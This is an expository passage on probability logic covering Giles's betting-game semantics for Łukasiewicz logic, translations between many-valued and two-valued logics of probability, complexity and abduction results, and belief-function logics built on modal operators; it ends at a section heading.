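Applied to belief claims, strong conjunction gives the lowest possible probability that both events occur, but it is less clear why anyone would combine statements by adding up their shortfalls from full truth. The mathematical physicist Robin Giles found a reason in the early 1970s, while looking for a logic for physical theories such as quantum mechanics, in which the same experiment can give different results when repeated. He published "A Non-classical Logic for Physics" in 1974. His "A Logic for Subjective Belief" followed in Harper and Hooker (1976), *Foundations of Probability Theory, Statistical Inference, and Statistical Theories of Science*.

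### A euro for every false statement

Roschger (2008), in *Dialogue Games for Fuzzy Logics*, reports that Giles distinguished two meanings of a physicist's statement that an experiment succeeds more often than it fails. The *avowed* meaning is the explanation the physicist would offer, perhaps about the share of successes in an endless series of trials. Nobody can complete such a series, and physicists with different experience may assign different probabilities with no way to settle who is right. The *tangible* meaning is an obligation that the physicist takes on by making the statement, and Giles expressed this obligation in money.

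Each atomic statement (one without connectives) belongs to an experiment that either succeeds or fails. Whoever asserts the statement pays the opponent one euro if a trial of the experiment fails. Suppose Berta believes h, "The bent coin lands heads", to degree 0.7 and k, "The old coin lands heads", to degree 0.6. On average she expects to pay 0.30 euros for asserting h and 0.40 euros for asserting k. This expected payment is the *risk* of the assertion, and it equals the speaker's subjective probability that the experiment fails.

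When both players have made assertions, Berta's risk is the total risk of her own assertions minus the total risk of Clara's. If Berta has asserted k twice and Clara has asserted h once, Berta expects to pay 0.80 and receive 0.30, so her risk is 0.50. She calculates this using only her own probabilities, which may differ from Clara's.

Giles defined even these probabilities through payments. In Roschger's version, h has probability 0.7 for Berta if she would assert h for any fee above 0.30 euros and ¬h for any fee above 0.70 euros. This resembles de Finetti's proposal to infer people's degrees of belief from the bets they consider fair.

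### Rules for compound statements

For compound statements, Giles borrowed the rules of a game that the German logician Paul Lorenzen invented in the late 1950s. Fermüller's *Dialogue Games for Many-Valued Logics* explains that Lorenzen called a formula valid if its proponent could defend it against every possible attack, and that his game led to intuitionistic logic. In Giles's game, the players break compound statements down until only atomic ones remain, then carry out the trials and pay. Each player can challenge each of the other's compound statements only once.

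- *Implication:* whoever asserts φ → ψ must assert ψ if the opponent asserts φ. The opponent may also let the statement pass.
- *Negation:* whoever asserts ¬φ must pay one euro if the opponent asserts φ.
- *Weak disjunction:* whoever asserts φ ∨ ψ must assert one of the two and may choose which.
- *Weak conjunction:* whoever asserts φ ∧ ψ must assert one of the two, and the opponent chooses which.
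- *Strong conjunction:* whoever asserts φ ⊙ ψ must either assert both or pay one euro.

Someone who asserts φ ∧ ψ has to stand by only one of the two. Giles justified this by a principle of limited liability, under which no single assertion may oblige anyone to risk more than one euro. Asserting both parts could cost two. He had no rule for strong conjunction. Fermüller and Metcalfe's *Giles's Game and the Proof Theory of Łukasiewicz Logic* supplies the one above, which keeps to the principle by letting the speaker pay a euro instead of asserting both parts.

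Roschger shows that this way out already follows from Giles's rules, because φ ⊙ ψ is short for ¬(φ → ¬ψ). If Berta asserts this formula and Clara challenges it by asserting φ → ¬ψ, Berta owes a euro. Berta can stop there, or she can assert φ, which forces Clara to assert ¬ψ. If she does, she can then assert ψ, so that Clara owes a euro too. The two debts cancel, leaving only Berta's assertions of φ and ψ.

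### From risks to truth degrees

Let s be the risk of φ and t the risk of ψ. If Berta asserts φ → ψ, Clara can challenge her by asserting φ. Clara then expects to pay s and Berta expects to pay t, so Berta's expected net loss is t − s. If t − s is negative, Clara does better not to challenge, and neither pays anything. The risk of φ → ψ is therefore max(0, t − s).

Berta chooses to assert the safer part of a weak disjunction, and Clara makes her assert the riskier part of a weak conjunction. Berta asserts both parts of a strong conjunction unless their risks add up to more than one euro. For ¬φ, Berta owes a euro but expects to get s back.

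| Assertion | Risk | Risk with h for φ and k for ψ | 1 − risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ → ψ | max(0, t − s) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| ¬φ | 1 − s | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| φ ∨ ψ | min(s, t) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| φ ∧ ψ | max(s, t) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| φ ⊙ ψ | min(1, s + t) | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The last column contains the Łukasiewicz values for 0.7 and 0.6. To see that they always agree, write x = 1 − s and y = 1 − t. Then t − s = x − y, and 1 minus the risk of the implication is

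1 − max(0, x − y) = min(1, 1 − x + y).

For the strong conjunction it is

1 − min(1, s + t) = max(0, 1 − s − t) = max(0, x + y − 1).

Fermüller and Metcalfe prove that the formulas still hold when the parts of a compound are themselves compounds and when the players have made other assertions. Suppose that Berta's risk from everything except φ → ψ is R. If Clara lets φ → ψ pass, Berta's risk stays at R, and if Clara challenges it, the risk becomes R + t − s. Clara chooses the larger, R + max(0, t − s). The implication therefore adds the same amount whatever else the players have asserted, and the order in which they deal with their statements doesn't matter. The proof checks this for implication, on either side of the game, and works up from atomic statements to longer formulas. The other connectives behave the same way.

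### Giles's theorem

A formula has the value 1 exactly when its risk is 0. This gives the theorem Giles proved in 1974, that a formula is valid in Łukasiewicz logic if and only if one can assert it without expecting a loss, whatever the risks of the atomic statements. Fermüller's *Re-visiting Giles's Game* (2022) also gives a version for degrees. If a formula has the value 0.8, the speaker's best strategy limits the risk to 0.2, and the opponent can prevent it from falling lower.

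The best strategy may depend on the probabilities. The formula (h → k) ∨ (k → h) is valid, and Berta can assert it safely by choosing k → h, because she thinks k is less probable than h. Someone who thought h was less probable than k would have to choose h → k.

Someone with no *expected* loss may still have to pay. If Berta asserts h → h and Clara challenges it, both end up asserting h, and each assertion gets its own toss. With probability 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21, Berta's toss fails and Clara's succeeds, so Berta loses a euro. The reverse is equally probable, so on average she loses nothing. Roschger points out that one could also calculate how much the payments vary around their average, which has no counterpart in Łukasiewicz logic. A cautious person might well care about this variation.

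The game can also distinguish formulas that are equivalent in classical logic. Roschger compares (a ∧ b) → c with a → (b → c). Let a and b have probability 0.3 and c probability 0.1. If Berta asserts (a ∧ b) → c, Clara can challenge it by asserting a ∧ b. Berta then makes Clara assert a or b, and must assert c herself. Clara expects to pay 0.70 and Berta 0.90, so Berta's risk is 0.20. If Berta asserts a → (b → c), Clara must assert both a and b before Berta has to assert c. That would cost Clara 1.40 on average, so she doesn't challenge the implication, and Berta's risk is 0.

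Changing the rules of the game can change the logic. Fermüller considers a game with unlimited liability, in which payments can be any real numbers and nobody may let an implication pass, and it leads to Abelian logic instead. *From Games to Truth Functions* (2014) gives general conditions on payments under which dialogue rules determine truth functions. According to Fermüller, Gödel logic and product logic provably have no game of this kind, and the modified games for them match only the valid formulas, not the degrees. Fermüller and Majer's *On semantic games for Łukasiewicz logic* describes several other games that lead to Łukasiewicz logic, including one with random choices. Giles's game adds a reason for the arithmetic, since expected payments add up and the limit on liability cuts the sum off at 1.

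### Why repeating oneself can cost money

A common objection to strong conjunction is that repeating a statement should make no difference. "The coin lands heads, and the coin lands heads" contains no more information than "The coin lands heads". But if h, the statement that the coin lands heads, has the value 0.7, then h ⊙ h has the value 0.4. A third h reduces it to 0.1, and a fourth to 0.

In Giles's game, Berta's assertion of h ⊙ h commits her to two bets on h, each with a risk of 0.30, for a total of 0.60. With four bets the risk would be 1.20, so she would rather pay one euro, and the value of the fourfold conjunction is 0. The total for two bets is still 0.60 if both are on a single toss, because Berta then pays two euros with probability 0.3. Someone who bets twice on the same horse likewise stands to lose twice as much, although they have only one opinion about the race. The survey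 *Multiple-valued Logics* cites Giles's reading as a "logic of risk and commitment" and finds it not far from linear logic, in which it matters how often one uses an assumption.

This is a good reply for commitments, but it doesn't make ⊙ a good translation of "and" in a sentence that merely repeats itself. Weak conjunction translates such a sentence better, because with h ∧ h the opponent can only choose between h and h, so the risk remains 0.30.

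### Heads and not heads

In the game, the truth degree of an atomic statement is the speaker's degree of belief in it, and truth functions determine the values of all compounds. Giles might therefore seem to have achieved what the collapse proof rules out, and Malinowski encourages this impression. After showing that probabilities can't be the truth values of a many-valued logic, he calls the values in Giles's game subjective probabilities, even for compounds, and concludes that subjective probability has found a satisfactory interpretation in Łukasiewicz logic.

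As a test, suppose Berta asserts p ∧ ¬p, where p is "The coin lands heads" for a fair coin. If Clara makes her assert p, Berta's risk is 0.50. If Clara makes her assert ¬p and then asserts p herself, Berta pays one euro and expects 0.50 back, so her risk is again 0.50. The value of p ∧ ¬p is therefore 0.5, which would be absurd as a degree of belief because no toss can land both heads and not heads.

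Fermüller denies that Giles confused probabilities with degrees of truth. Any single trial either succeeds or fails, but in the game every assertion refers to its own trial. On this reading, "p or not p" means that one trial succeeds or another fails, and "p and not p" means that one succeeds and another fails. This removes the contradiction, since one toss can land heads and the next tails. But it doesn't explain why "p and not p" has the value 0.5 for a fair coin, since the probability that the first of two tosses lands heads and the second tails is 0.25. The value is 0.5 because Clara chooses one conjunct before any toss, and Berta has to bet on that conjunct alone.

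The time of the choice matters more than the number of tosses. Suppose there is only one toss, the coin lies under a cup, and every mention of p refers to this coin. If Clara has to choose before anyone lifts the cup, Berta's risk is still 0.50. If Clara may look first, she will choose whichever conjunct is false, and Berta will always pay a euro. The value of p ∧ ¬p is then 0, which is the probability of "heads and not heads".

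For every compound, if the players know the results when they make their choices, each atomic statement has a risk of 0 or 1, and the rules reduce to the classical truth tables. The speaker then pays one euro exactly when the compound is false, so her expected payment beforehand is the probability that it is false. The probability of a compound proposition is therefore 1 minus the expected payment when the players choose *after* learning the facts, while the Łukasiewicz value is 1 minus the expected payment when they must choose *before*. This means that the Łukasiewicz value reflects the price of a compound commitment rather than a degree of belief in a compound proposition.

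### Bets on belief claims

The two-layer logic of Hájek and colleagues has room for both. Let the atomic statements of the game be belief claims, and let asserting Pφ mean betting one euro on φ. The risk of Pφ is then the probability that φ is false, and 1 minus the risk is μ(φ), as the definition of Pφ requires. Connectives inside P belong to the event on which someone bets, and the facts decide whether it has occurred. Connectives outside P determine who has to make which bets, and the players decide this before they know the facts. For Berta's beliefs about rain and wind, the bets are these:

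| Assertion | Commitment | Risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pr ⊙ Pw | a bet on rain and a bet on wind, or one euro | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pr ∧ Pw | a bet on rain or a bet on wind, as the opponent chooses | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| P(r ∧ w) | one bet on rain and wind together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pr ∧ P¬r | a bet on rain or a bet on no rain, as the opponent chooses | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| P(r ∧ ¬r) | one bet on an impossible event | 1 | 0 |

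The last two rows distinguish the two readings of "rain and not rain". Berta can reasonably accept some obligation to bet on whichever side Clara chooses, and 0.3 expresses how good that deal is for her. But she has no belief at all in the impossible event that it both rains and does not rain. Repeatable experiments are also no longer necessary, because expected payments add up even if all the bets concern the same day.

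Giles allowed the atomic statements to have any risks from 0 to 1, so the game explains the outer connectives but not the laws of probability. The axioms for P must ensure that the risks are consistent with a probability. Giles's theorem then extends to belief claims. A compound belief claim is wholly true for every probability exactly when anyone whose degrees of belief are probabilities can assert it without expecting a loss.

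The conditional axiom, P(r → w) → (Pr → Pw), is even safer. If Berta asserts it, Clara can make Berta bet on wind only by betting on both "if rain, then wind" and rain herself. Suppose all three bets concern the same day. If there is no wind, Berta loses her bet, but Clara also loses her bet on "if rain, then wind" if it rained, or her bet on rain if it didn't. Berta therefore never loses money on the axiom.

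## Does this logic say more than a two-valued logic of probability?

Zawirski recalled the objection that a new logic is unnecessary if two-valued logic can accommodate probability. *A logic for reasoning about probabilities* (Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo 1988; full version 1990) shows that it can, by presenting a language for statements such as "This event is at least twice as probable as that one", which are either true or false.

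Their logic also has two layers, and its inner formulas are the same classical descriptions of events. The simplest outer statements are linear inequalities with whole-number coefficients, for example

2μ(r) − μ(w) ≥ 1.

Since 2μ(r) − 1 equals μ(r) − μ(¬r), this means that rain is more probable than no rain by at least the probability of wind. For Berta the left-hand side is 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8, so the statement is false. Fractional bounds can also be expressed, because μ(r) ≥ 0.7 is equivalent to 10μ(r) ≥ 7. Classical connectives join the inequalities, and the models are the same as before. Baldi and colleagues gave translations in both directions between this logic and that of Hájek and colleagues.

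### From inequalities to Łukasiewicz formulas

The first translation uses McNaughton's theorem. For an inequality t ≥ c, the expression t − c + 1 is at least 1 exactly when the inequality holds, and this stays true if we cut the expression off at 0 and 1. The resulting function is continuous and piecewise linear with integer coefficients, so by the theorem some Łukasiewicz formula expresses it. Replacing the formula's letters with belief claims and putting Δ in front completes the translation.

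For the inequality above, with x for μ(r) and y for μ(w), the expression is 2x − y − 1 + 1 = 2x − y. One formula with this function, cut off at 0 and 1, is

(Pr ⊖ (Pw ⊖ Pr)) ⊕ (Pr ⊖ Pw).

If x is at least y, the two parts are x and x − y, which add up to 2x − y. If x is less than y, the second part is 0 and the first is 2x − y, or 0 if that is negative. Berta's value is 0.7 ⊕ 0.1 = 0.8, which Δ maps to 0.

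Δ is needed because the outer connectives agree with the classical ones only on the values 0 and 1. Without it, the negation of Berta's false inequality would have the value 0.2 instead of 1. A statement follows from others in the two-valued logic exactly when its translation with Δ follows from their translations.

It is easy to go wrong when translating by hand. "Rain is at least twice as probable as wind" seems to be (Pw ⊕ Pw) → Pr. But suppose someone is certain of rain and believes in wind to degree 0.6. Then Pw ⊕ Pw has the value 1 because the sum stops there, and the implication is wholly true, although 1 is less than twice 0.6. As in the additivity axiom, the remedy is to subtract instead:

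Δ(Pw → (Pr ⊖ Pw)).

Now the implication has the value 0.6 → 0.4 = 0.8, so its Δ is 0. In general the implication is wholly true exactly when y is at most x − y or y is 0, that is, when x is at least 2y.

### From Łukasiewicz formulas to inequalities

The truth function of any Łukasiewicz formula, with or without Δ, is a maximum of minimums. The items inside the minimums are linear expressions cut off at 0 and 1, or functions that jump from 0 to 1 as soon as such an expression becomes positive. A maximum of minimums is 1 exactly when all the items of at least one minimum are 1. So the formula is wholly true exactly when a certain "or" of "and"s of inequalities is true. Some short examples:

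| Formula | Wholly true exactly when |
|---|---|
| Pr → Pw | μ(w) − μ(r) ≥ 0 |
| Pr ⊕ Pw | μ(r) + μ(w) ≥ 1 |
| Pr ⊙ Pw | μ(r) + μ(w) ≥ 2 |
| Pr ∨ Pw | μ(r) ≥ 1 or μ(w) ≥ 1 |
| ¬Δ¬Pr | μ(r) > 0 |

This translation preserves whether a statement is fully true, but not its degree of truth when it is less than fully true. Pr → Pw has the value 0.9 for Berta and might have the value 0.1 for someone else, but both get the same false inequality. The degree can be recovered from a set of inequalities, one for each rational threshold. For example, the implication has at least the value 0.9 exactly when rain is at most 0.1 more probable than wind, which is the inequality 10μ(r) − 10μ(w) ≤ 1.

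If the many-valued logic has the product as well as Δ, both translations extend to polynomial inequalities, which can express independence. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) adapts the original two translations to a logic for information that may be incomplete or contradictory.

### Comparing sums without Δ

No formula without Δ is wholly true exactly when rain is more probable than wind. The other connectives are continuous, so a formula that is wholly true whenever rain is more probable than wind must also be wholly true when the two are equally probable.

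Baldi and colleagues call the presence of Δ an "eyesore" and remove it by changing the notation. They use *hypersequents of relations*, which Agata Ciabattoni, Christian Fermüller and George Metcalfe had devised for proofs in Łukasiewicz logic. The basic unit compares two lists of statements by their total shortfalls from full truth, which have no upper limit. Γ ⪯ Δ, where Γ and Δ here stand for lists, holds when the shortfalls in Γ add up to at least as much as those in Δ. In Giles's game, this means that if Clara has asserted Γ and Berta has asserted Δ, Berta expects no loss.

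"Rain is at least twice as probable as wind" becomes

Pw, Pw ⪯ Pr, ⊥,

where ⊥ is wholly false and so has a shortfall of 1. If rain is certain and wind has probability 0.6, the left-hand total is 0.8 and the right-hand total is 0 + 1, so the comparison fails, as it should. In general it requires 2(1 − y) ≥ (1 − x) + 1, which simplifies to 2y ≤ x.

A hypersequent is a row of comparisons, each between the totals of two lists, and it holds if at least one of the comparisons does. To negate a comparison, one swaps the lists and replaces ⪯ with the strict sign ≺. Any statement of the two-valued logic can be written as an "and" of "or"s of inequalities and negated inequalities, and each "or" becomes one hypersequent. Δ isn't needed because each comparison is either true or false. This isn't a translation into plain Łukasiewicz formulas, though, because it relies on the signs between the lists to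 give a yes or no.

The notation comes with rules of proof, which are complete for finitely many premises. One rule lets a proof use statements that don't occur in its conclusion, which makes automatic search harder. In 2020 it was an open question whether the other rules were enough without it. Baldi and colleagues also used the calculus to give a new proof that the axioms of Fagin and colleagues are complete. The original proof relied on linear programming.

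### Which system is simpler?

| | Two-valued logic | Many-valued logic |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest outer statements | linear inequalities | Pφ |
| Outer connectives | classical | Łukasiewicz |
| Principles of probability | three axioms and a rule | three axioms and a rule |
| Arithmetic | seven axioms for inequalities | the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic |

The two logics have similar principles of probability. In the two-valued logic, additivity is the equation μ(φ ∧ ψ) + μ(φ ∧ ¬ψ) = μ(φ), which corresponds to a theorem that Hájek and colleagues derived with ⊕. The two-valued logic also has seven axioms for manipulating inequalities, such as by reordering terms, adding two inequalities or multiplying by a positive number. Łukasiewicz logic does not need counterparts to these axioms because its connectives already add and subtract.

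Baldi and colleagues also note that the many-valued logic has only one modality, P, while the two-valued logic can be seen as having infinitely many. An inequality such as "2μ(φ) − μ(ψ) ≥ 1" can be regarded as a modality applied to φ and ψ together, and there is one for each choice of coefficients.

This shortens the grammar, but not always the statements. "At least 100 times as probable" needs only one numeral in an inequality, while the formula with repeated subtraction contains Pw 100 times. The Łukasiewicz axioms look short only because the hard part is proving them complete.

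The translation's advantage is clearer for products of probabilities. Fagin and colleagues axiomatised their polynomial inequalities only by using the general theory of the real numbers, and a later system that stayed within their language needed a rule with infinitely many premises. The translation gives a system with a few axioms and rules that each have finitely many premises.

### How hard it is to check

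In the language of linear inequalities, deciding whether some probability makes a statement true is NP-complete. A proposed solution can be checked quickly, but finding one is as hard as for any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Fagin and colleagues proved this for their logic, and Hájek and Tulipani proved it for the many-valued one in 2001. Adding Δ or truth constants does not make the problem harder. With products, the problem is in PSPACE for both logics, so a computer can solve it using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the formula, though perhaps not in a reasonable time.

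If some probability satisfies a formula, then so does one where the number of worlds with positive weight is at most one more than the number of events the formula mentions. This makes a quick check possible even for a formula with 120 letters, which has 2 to the power 120 possible worlds. If that formula mentions nine events, ten worlds are enough.

Finger, Flaminio and colleagues turned this into a working program in *Satisfiability for Probability Modalities* (2026). The cut-offs are the main difficulty. For each connective, the program tries the cases where the cut-off applies and where it doesn't. Once these choices are fixed, only linear equations and inequalities remain. The program adds possible worlds to the calculation only as needed.

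The test used 16,000 random formulas, each joining three strong disjunctions by weak conjunction. Every disjunction had three belief claims, each negated with probability 1/2. The events in these claims were random conjunctions of clauses with three letters each, drawn from 120 propositional letters. Nearly all formulas were satisfiable when the events had few clauses, but only about two thirds were satisfiable above about 4.25 clauses per letter.

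The drop occurs because events with too many clauses become contradictory. A contradictory event has probability 0, so a negated claim about it has the value 1 and makes its disjunction wholly true. A disjunction of three claims contains at least one negated claim with probability 7/8, and all three disjunctions do with probability (7/8)³ ≈ 0.67. Only 21 formulas exceeded the two-hour limit, all before or at the drop.

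### Explaining an observed probability

The example of the town where at least 20% of days were both rainy and cold comes from a study of *abduction*, the search for explanations. Flaminio and colleagues define an abduction problem by a theory, an observation, a list of events that may serve as hypotheses, and the values an explanation may use, such as whole percentages. A *sufficient solution* is a set of bounds on the probabilities of hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the observation. A *full solution* is an entire probability distribution that meets the same conditions.

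The explanation given earlier, which fixed the shares of both warm and sunny days, is a sufficient solution, but it assumes more than it has to. Let w now be the share of warm days and s the share of days both sunny and warm. By the theory, the share of cold days is 1.5w, that of rainy or cold days is 2s, and that of rainy days is greater than s. The share of days both rainy and cold is therefore more than

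1.5w + s − 2s = 1.5w − s ≥ 0.5w,

because s cannot exceed w. So "At least 40% of the days were warm" explains the 20% by itself, while 39% would guarantee only a little over 19.5%. Flaminio and colleagues prefer sufficient solutions that cannot be weakened any further, as this one can't. (Their own example of such a solution includes two more bounds, which this calculation shows to be unnecessary.) Among full solutions they prefer those with the highest entropy, which spread the probability most evenly.

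Checking whether a proposed sufficient solution is correct takes two tests, one for consistency and one for entailment, each about as hard as satisfiability. Deciding whether a sufficient solution exists is probably harder, because the problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most researchers believe is larger than NP. A full solution is easy to check, since every probability can be read off from it, but it may be enormously long. If only short full solutions are allowed, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

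For some simple theories the order of difficulty is reversed. Suppose that black ice or fog on at least 40% of days leads to accidents on at least half of all days, and that accidents or snowdrifts on at least two days in seven lead to traffic jams on at least one day in seven. Fog on 40% of days then explains jams on at least one day in seven. For theories of this form, one can quickly decide whether a sufficient solution exists by testing the hypotheses one by one, but the question about short full solutions remains NP-complete.

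Flaminio and colleagues also translate the more usual kind of probabilistic abduction, which looks for the most probable explanation of an event. Suppose p alone would explain an event, q and r together would also explain it, and p, q and r have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Then p is the better explanation, because "q and r" has probability at most 1/4.

These definitions don't use intermediate truth degrees. They require every formula of the theory and the observation to be wholly true, so one could state the same problems with linear inequalities. Łukasiewicz logic does provide a shortcut in the proofs. An inference is valid in Łukasiewicz logic exactly when replacing each letter p by Pp gives a valid inference about probability, because the probabilities of single letters don't constrain each other. Results about the difficulty of abduction in Łukasiewicz logic therefore carry over.

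### What the degrees add

The two-valued logic cannot directly express "Rain is not much more probable than wind" without first setting a limit on the difference. If the limit is 0.1, the statement is true for a difference of 0.10 and false for 0.11. The Łukasiewicz formula Pr → Pw needs no limit, and its value falls only from 0.90 to 0.89. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár see the purpose of the many-valued approach as expressing properties that a probability distribution has to some degree.

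The degrees involve a choice too, because a two-valued statement doesn't determine how false it is when it fails. Suppose rain has probability 0.2 and wind 0.5. "Rain is at least twice as probable as wind" is false. Without its Δ, the formula with subtraction has the value 0.5 → 0 = 0.5, while the formula from the recipe based on McNaughton's theorem has the value 1 + 0.2 − 2 · 0.5 = 0.2. The two formulas are wholly true in exactly the same cases, and the phrase "twice as probable" gives no reason to prefer either.

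Inequalities can also distinguish any beliefs that truth degrees can. If two people give an event different probabilities, some rational number lies between the two, and the inequality with that number as its threshold is true for one person and false for the other. Zawirski's critics were therefore right that two-valued logic can accommodate probability, and either system works for someone interested only in what follows with certainty from precise premises. The many-valued logic is useful for comparisons that are themselves a matter of degree, and for doing the arithmetic of probability with a single modality and a few connectives.

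## What if degrees of belief are not probabilities?

The negation axiom makes the degrees of belief in φ and ¬φ add up to 1. Someone who knows nothing about the weather at a distant mountain hut must therefore divide 1 between "It's raining there" and "It isn't". An even split gives this person the same degrees of belief as someone with long records of rain there on half of such days. It also depends on how one lists the possibilities. Rain gets 0.5 if they are rain and no rain, but 1/3 if they are rain, snow and dry weather, although the person knows no more about the hut in the second case.

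One option is to let the degrees of belief in a statement and in its negation both be low. A person without evidence then believes to degree 0 both that it will rain and that it won't, while someone who has studied such records believes each to degree 0.5. Dubois, Godo and Prade (2023) write in *An elementary belief function logic* that the basic reason for developing theories of uncertainty beyond probability was to represent partial knowledge, including total ignorance.

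The obvious objection is that an opponent could exploit the ignorant person by betting. If the person were willing both to buy and to sell bets at a price of 0, the opponent could take a bet on rain and a bet on no rain for nothing and collect a euro in any weather. A defender can reply that a degree of belief is only the highest price at which the person would buy a bet, and that they would ask more to sell one. Nobody can then exploit them, but at prices between the two, their beliefs don't determine what they should do.

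### Evidence about sets of possibilities

The best-known theory of this kind goes back to the statistician Arthur Dempster, who published its basic idea in 1967, and to Glenn Shafer, who turned it into a theory of evidence in the 1970s. Suppose Clara phones Berta from the hut on a bad line. Berta trusts Clara completely but isn't sure what she heard. With probability 0.5 Clara said that it was raining, with probability 0.3 she said that it was raining or snowing, and with probability 0.2 she said nothing about the weather. Let r, s and d stand for rain, snow and dry weather, exactly one of which is the case. (Ignore sleet.) Berta's evidence then has these weights:

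- 0.5 on {rain}
- 0.3 on {rain, snow}
- 0.2 on {rain, snow, dry}

A *mass function* assigns each non-empty set of possibilities a weight, or *mass*, so that the masses add up to 1. A set's mass is the share of the evidence that places the truth somewhere in that set without narrowing it down further. The *belief* in φ is the total mass of the sets where φ is true in every possibility. The *plausibility* of φ is the total mass of the sets where φ is true in at least one possibility, which equals 1 minus the belief in ¬φ.

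| Event | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.5 | 1 |
| snow | 0 | 0.5 |
| dry | 0 | 0.2 |
| rain or snow | 0.8 | 1 |
| rain or dry (no snow) | 0.5 | 1 |
| snow or dry (no rain) | 0 | 0.5 |

Berta has some belief in rain and none in its negation, yet it is still quite plausible that there is no rain. If all the mass were on single possibilities, belief and plausibility would be the same ordinary probability. Otherwise, belief is the lower bound and plausibility the upper bound on any probability we get by dividing each set's mass among its members.

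The mass that a piece of evidence doesn't commit goes to the set of all possibilities, not to the negation of the supported statement. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* gives the example of an expert who is 70% certain that p or q is true and says nothing more. The disjunction gets a mass of 0.7 and a trivially true statement gets the other 0.3, so the belief in "neither p nor q" is 0.

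### The probability that the evidence establishes rain

Hájek and colleagues left belief functions as an open problem in 1995, but they suspected that extra modalities would help to avoid very cumbersome axioms. Philippe Smets had already observed in 1988 that the degree of belief in φ given by a belief function is the probability of a modal statement, □φ. This statement means that the evidence establishes φ, that is, φ is true in every world consistent with the evidence. In work first published in 2001, Godo, Hájek and Esteva (2003) built a logic on this idea. They defined Bφ, "φ is believed", as P□φ, and took its truth degree to be the degree of belief in φ.

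In Berta's case, □r is true if Clara said that it was raining, so P□r has the degree 0.5. P□¬r has the degree 0 because nothing Clara may have said would establish that it isn't raining. □r and □¬r exclude each other, and the remaining probability of 0.5 belongs to a third case, ¬□r ∧ ¬□¬r, in which Clara's words leave the question open. So P is still an ordinary probability that satisfies all the axioms for "probable", but it now applies to events like "The evidence establishes that it's raining" instead of "It's raining".

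Sometimes proof is the event that matters. If an insurer pays only for proven rain damage, the claim is worth the payout times the probability of proof, which may be much lower than the probability of rain.

Put into the axioms for "probable", B behaves as follows:

| Axiom | Does it hold for B? | Berta's values |
|---|---|---|
| Bφ, for φ a classical axiom | yes | 1 |
| B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | yes | with "rain or snow" for φ and rain for ψ: 0.5 → (0.8 → 0.5) = 1 |
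| B¬φ ↔ ¬Bφ | only from left to right | for rain: 0 and 0.5 |
| B(φ ∨ ψ) ↔ [(Bφ → B(φ ∧ ψ)) → Bψ] | only from right to left | for rain and snow: 0.8 and 0.5 |

The conditional axiom still holds because □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) is a law of modal logic, so its degree under P is 1. Applying P's own conditional axiom twice then moves P inside the arrows. Adams's rule therefore still holds if we measure uncertainty as 1 minus the degree of belief.

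Half of the negation axiom survives because consistent evidence can't establish both φ and ¬φ. Half of the additivity axiom survives because P is additive for statements with a box. If μ is the probability, then

μ(□φ ∨ □ψ) = μ(□φ) + μ(□ψ) − μ(□(φ ∧ ψ)),

since establishing φ and establishing ψ amounts to establishing both together. Whatever establishes φ or establishes ψ also establishes "φ or ψ", so μ(□(φ ∨ ψ)) is at least as large as this. It can be larger, because evidence can establish a disjunction without establishing either part. If Clara said "rain or snow", □(r ∨ s) is true and □r ∨ □s is false. The mass of 0.3 for this case is the difference between 0.8 and 0.5 in the table.

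The same argument for three, four or more events gives longer and longer inequalities, and a belief function has to satisfy all of them. Axioms about B alone would have to include this infinite list. If P and □ are separate modalities, the inequalities follow from a few axioms for each.

Even comparisons of belief need not follow the rules of probability. If someone thinks snow and dry weather are equally probable, they must also think "rain or snow" and "rain or dry" are equally probable, because rain excludes both snow and dry weather. Berta believes in snow and in dry weather to degree 0, but she believes "rain or snow" to degree 0.8 and "rain or dry" only to degree 0.5.

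### A model without relations between worlds

Godo and colleagues used the modal logic S5, whose models divide the possible worlds into groups of worlds that a person can't tell apart. □φ is true in a world if φ is true in every world of its group. Clara's call requires six worlds. One rainy world forms the group for "It's raining" (probability 0.5), a rainy and a snowy world form the group for "rain or snow" (0.3), and a rainy, a snowy and a dry world form the group for a call without news of the weather (0.2). Berta's beliefs don't depend on how the probability is distributed inside a group.

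Dubois and colleagues find it hard to see why imprecise information should consist in worlds that look alike. They also point out that S5 has many formulas with no counterpart in the theory of belief functions, such as □□r or the mixed formula r ∧ □s. They therefore replace S5 with a small logic called MEL ("minimal epistemic logic"), which Mohua Banerjee and Dubois had developed. Its simplest formulas have the form □φ, where φ is a classical formula without boxes. Classical connectives combine these into larger formulas. A model of MEL is a non-empty set E of worlds, the ones that somebody's information leaves open. □φ is true in E if φ is true in every world in E, so no relation between worlds is needed.

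The probability now applies to such sets instead of to worlds, and a probability on non-empty sets of worlds is exactly a mass function. Berta's three masses therefore fully specify the model. Dubois and colleagues prove that, for finitely many letters, a function on classical formulas is a belief function if and only if some probability on MEL formulas gives □φ the same value that the function gives φ.

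The resulting logic has three layers. Classical formulas describe the weather, MEL formulas describe what the evidence establishes, and Łukasiewicz formulas combine claims about the probability of the latter. It can express more than beliefs. The mass of {rain, snow}, for example, is the truth degree of

P(□(r ∨ s) ∧ ¬□r ∧ ¬□s),

We can assign a probability to a claim about what the evidence establishes, as in "Probably the evidence establishes rain or snow, but neither one in particular". The formula P(□r ∨ □¬r) gives the probability that Clara's call settled whether it was raining, which is 0.5. Dubois and colleagues regard MEL as a logic for reasoning about another person's beliefs, because we can know that Clara knows whether it is raining without knowing the answer ourselves.

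The axioms for P are the same as before, and they are complete for finitely many premises by the same argument as for probability. Adding the additivity axiom for B gives the logic for probability again. Dubois and colleagues call it far from obvious that their proofs can always reach the best lower bound for a belief, but for finitely many premises with rational bounds this seems to follow from their completeness theorem. The lowest belief that such premises allow is rational, so a formula can state it as a bound, and every formula that is wholly true in all models of the premises has a proof.

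### Certainty that takes the minimum

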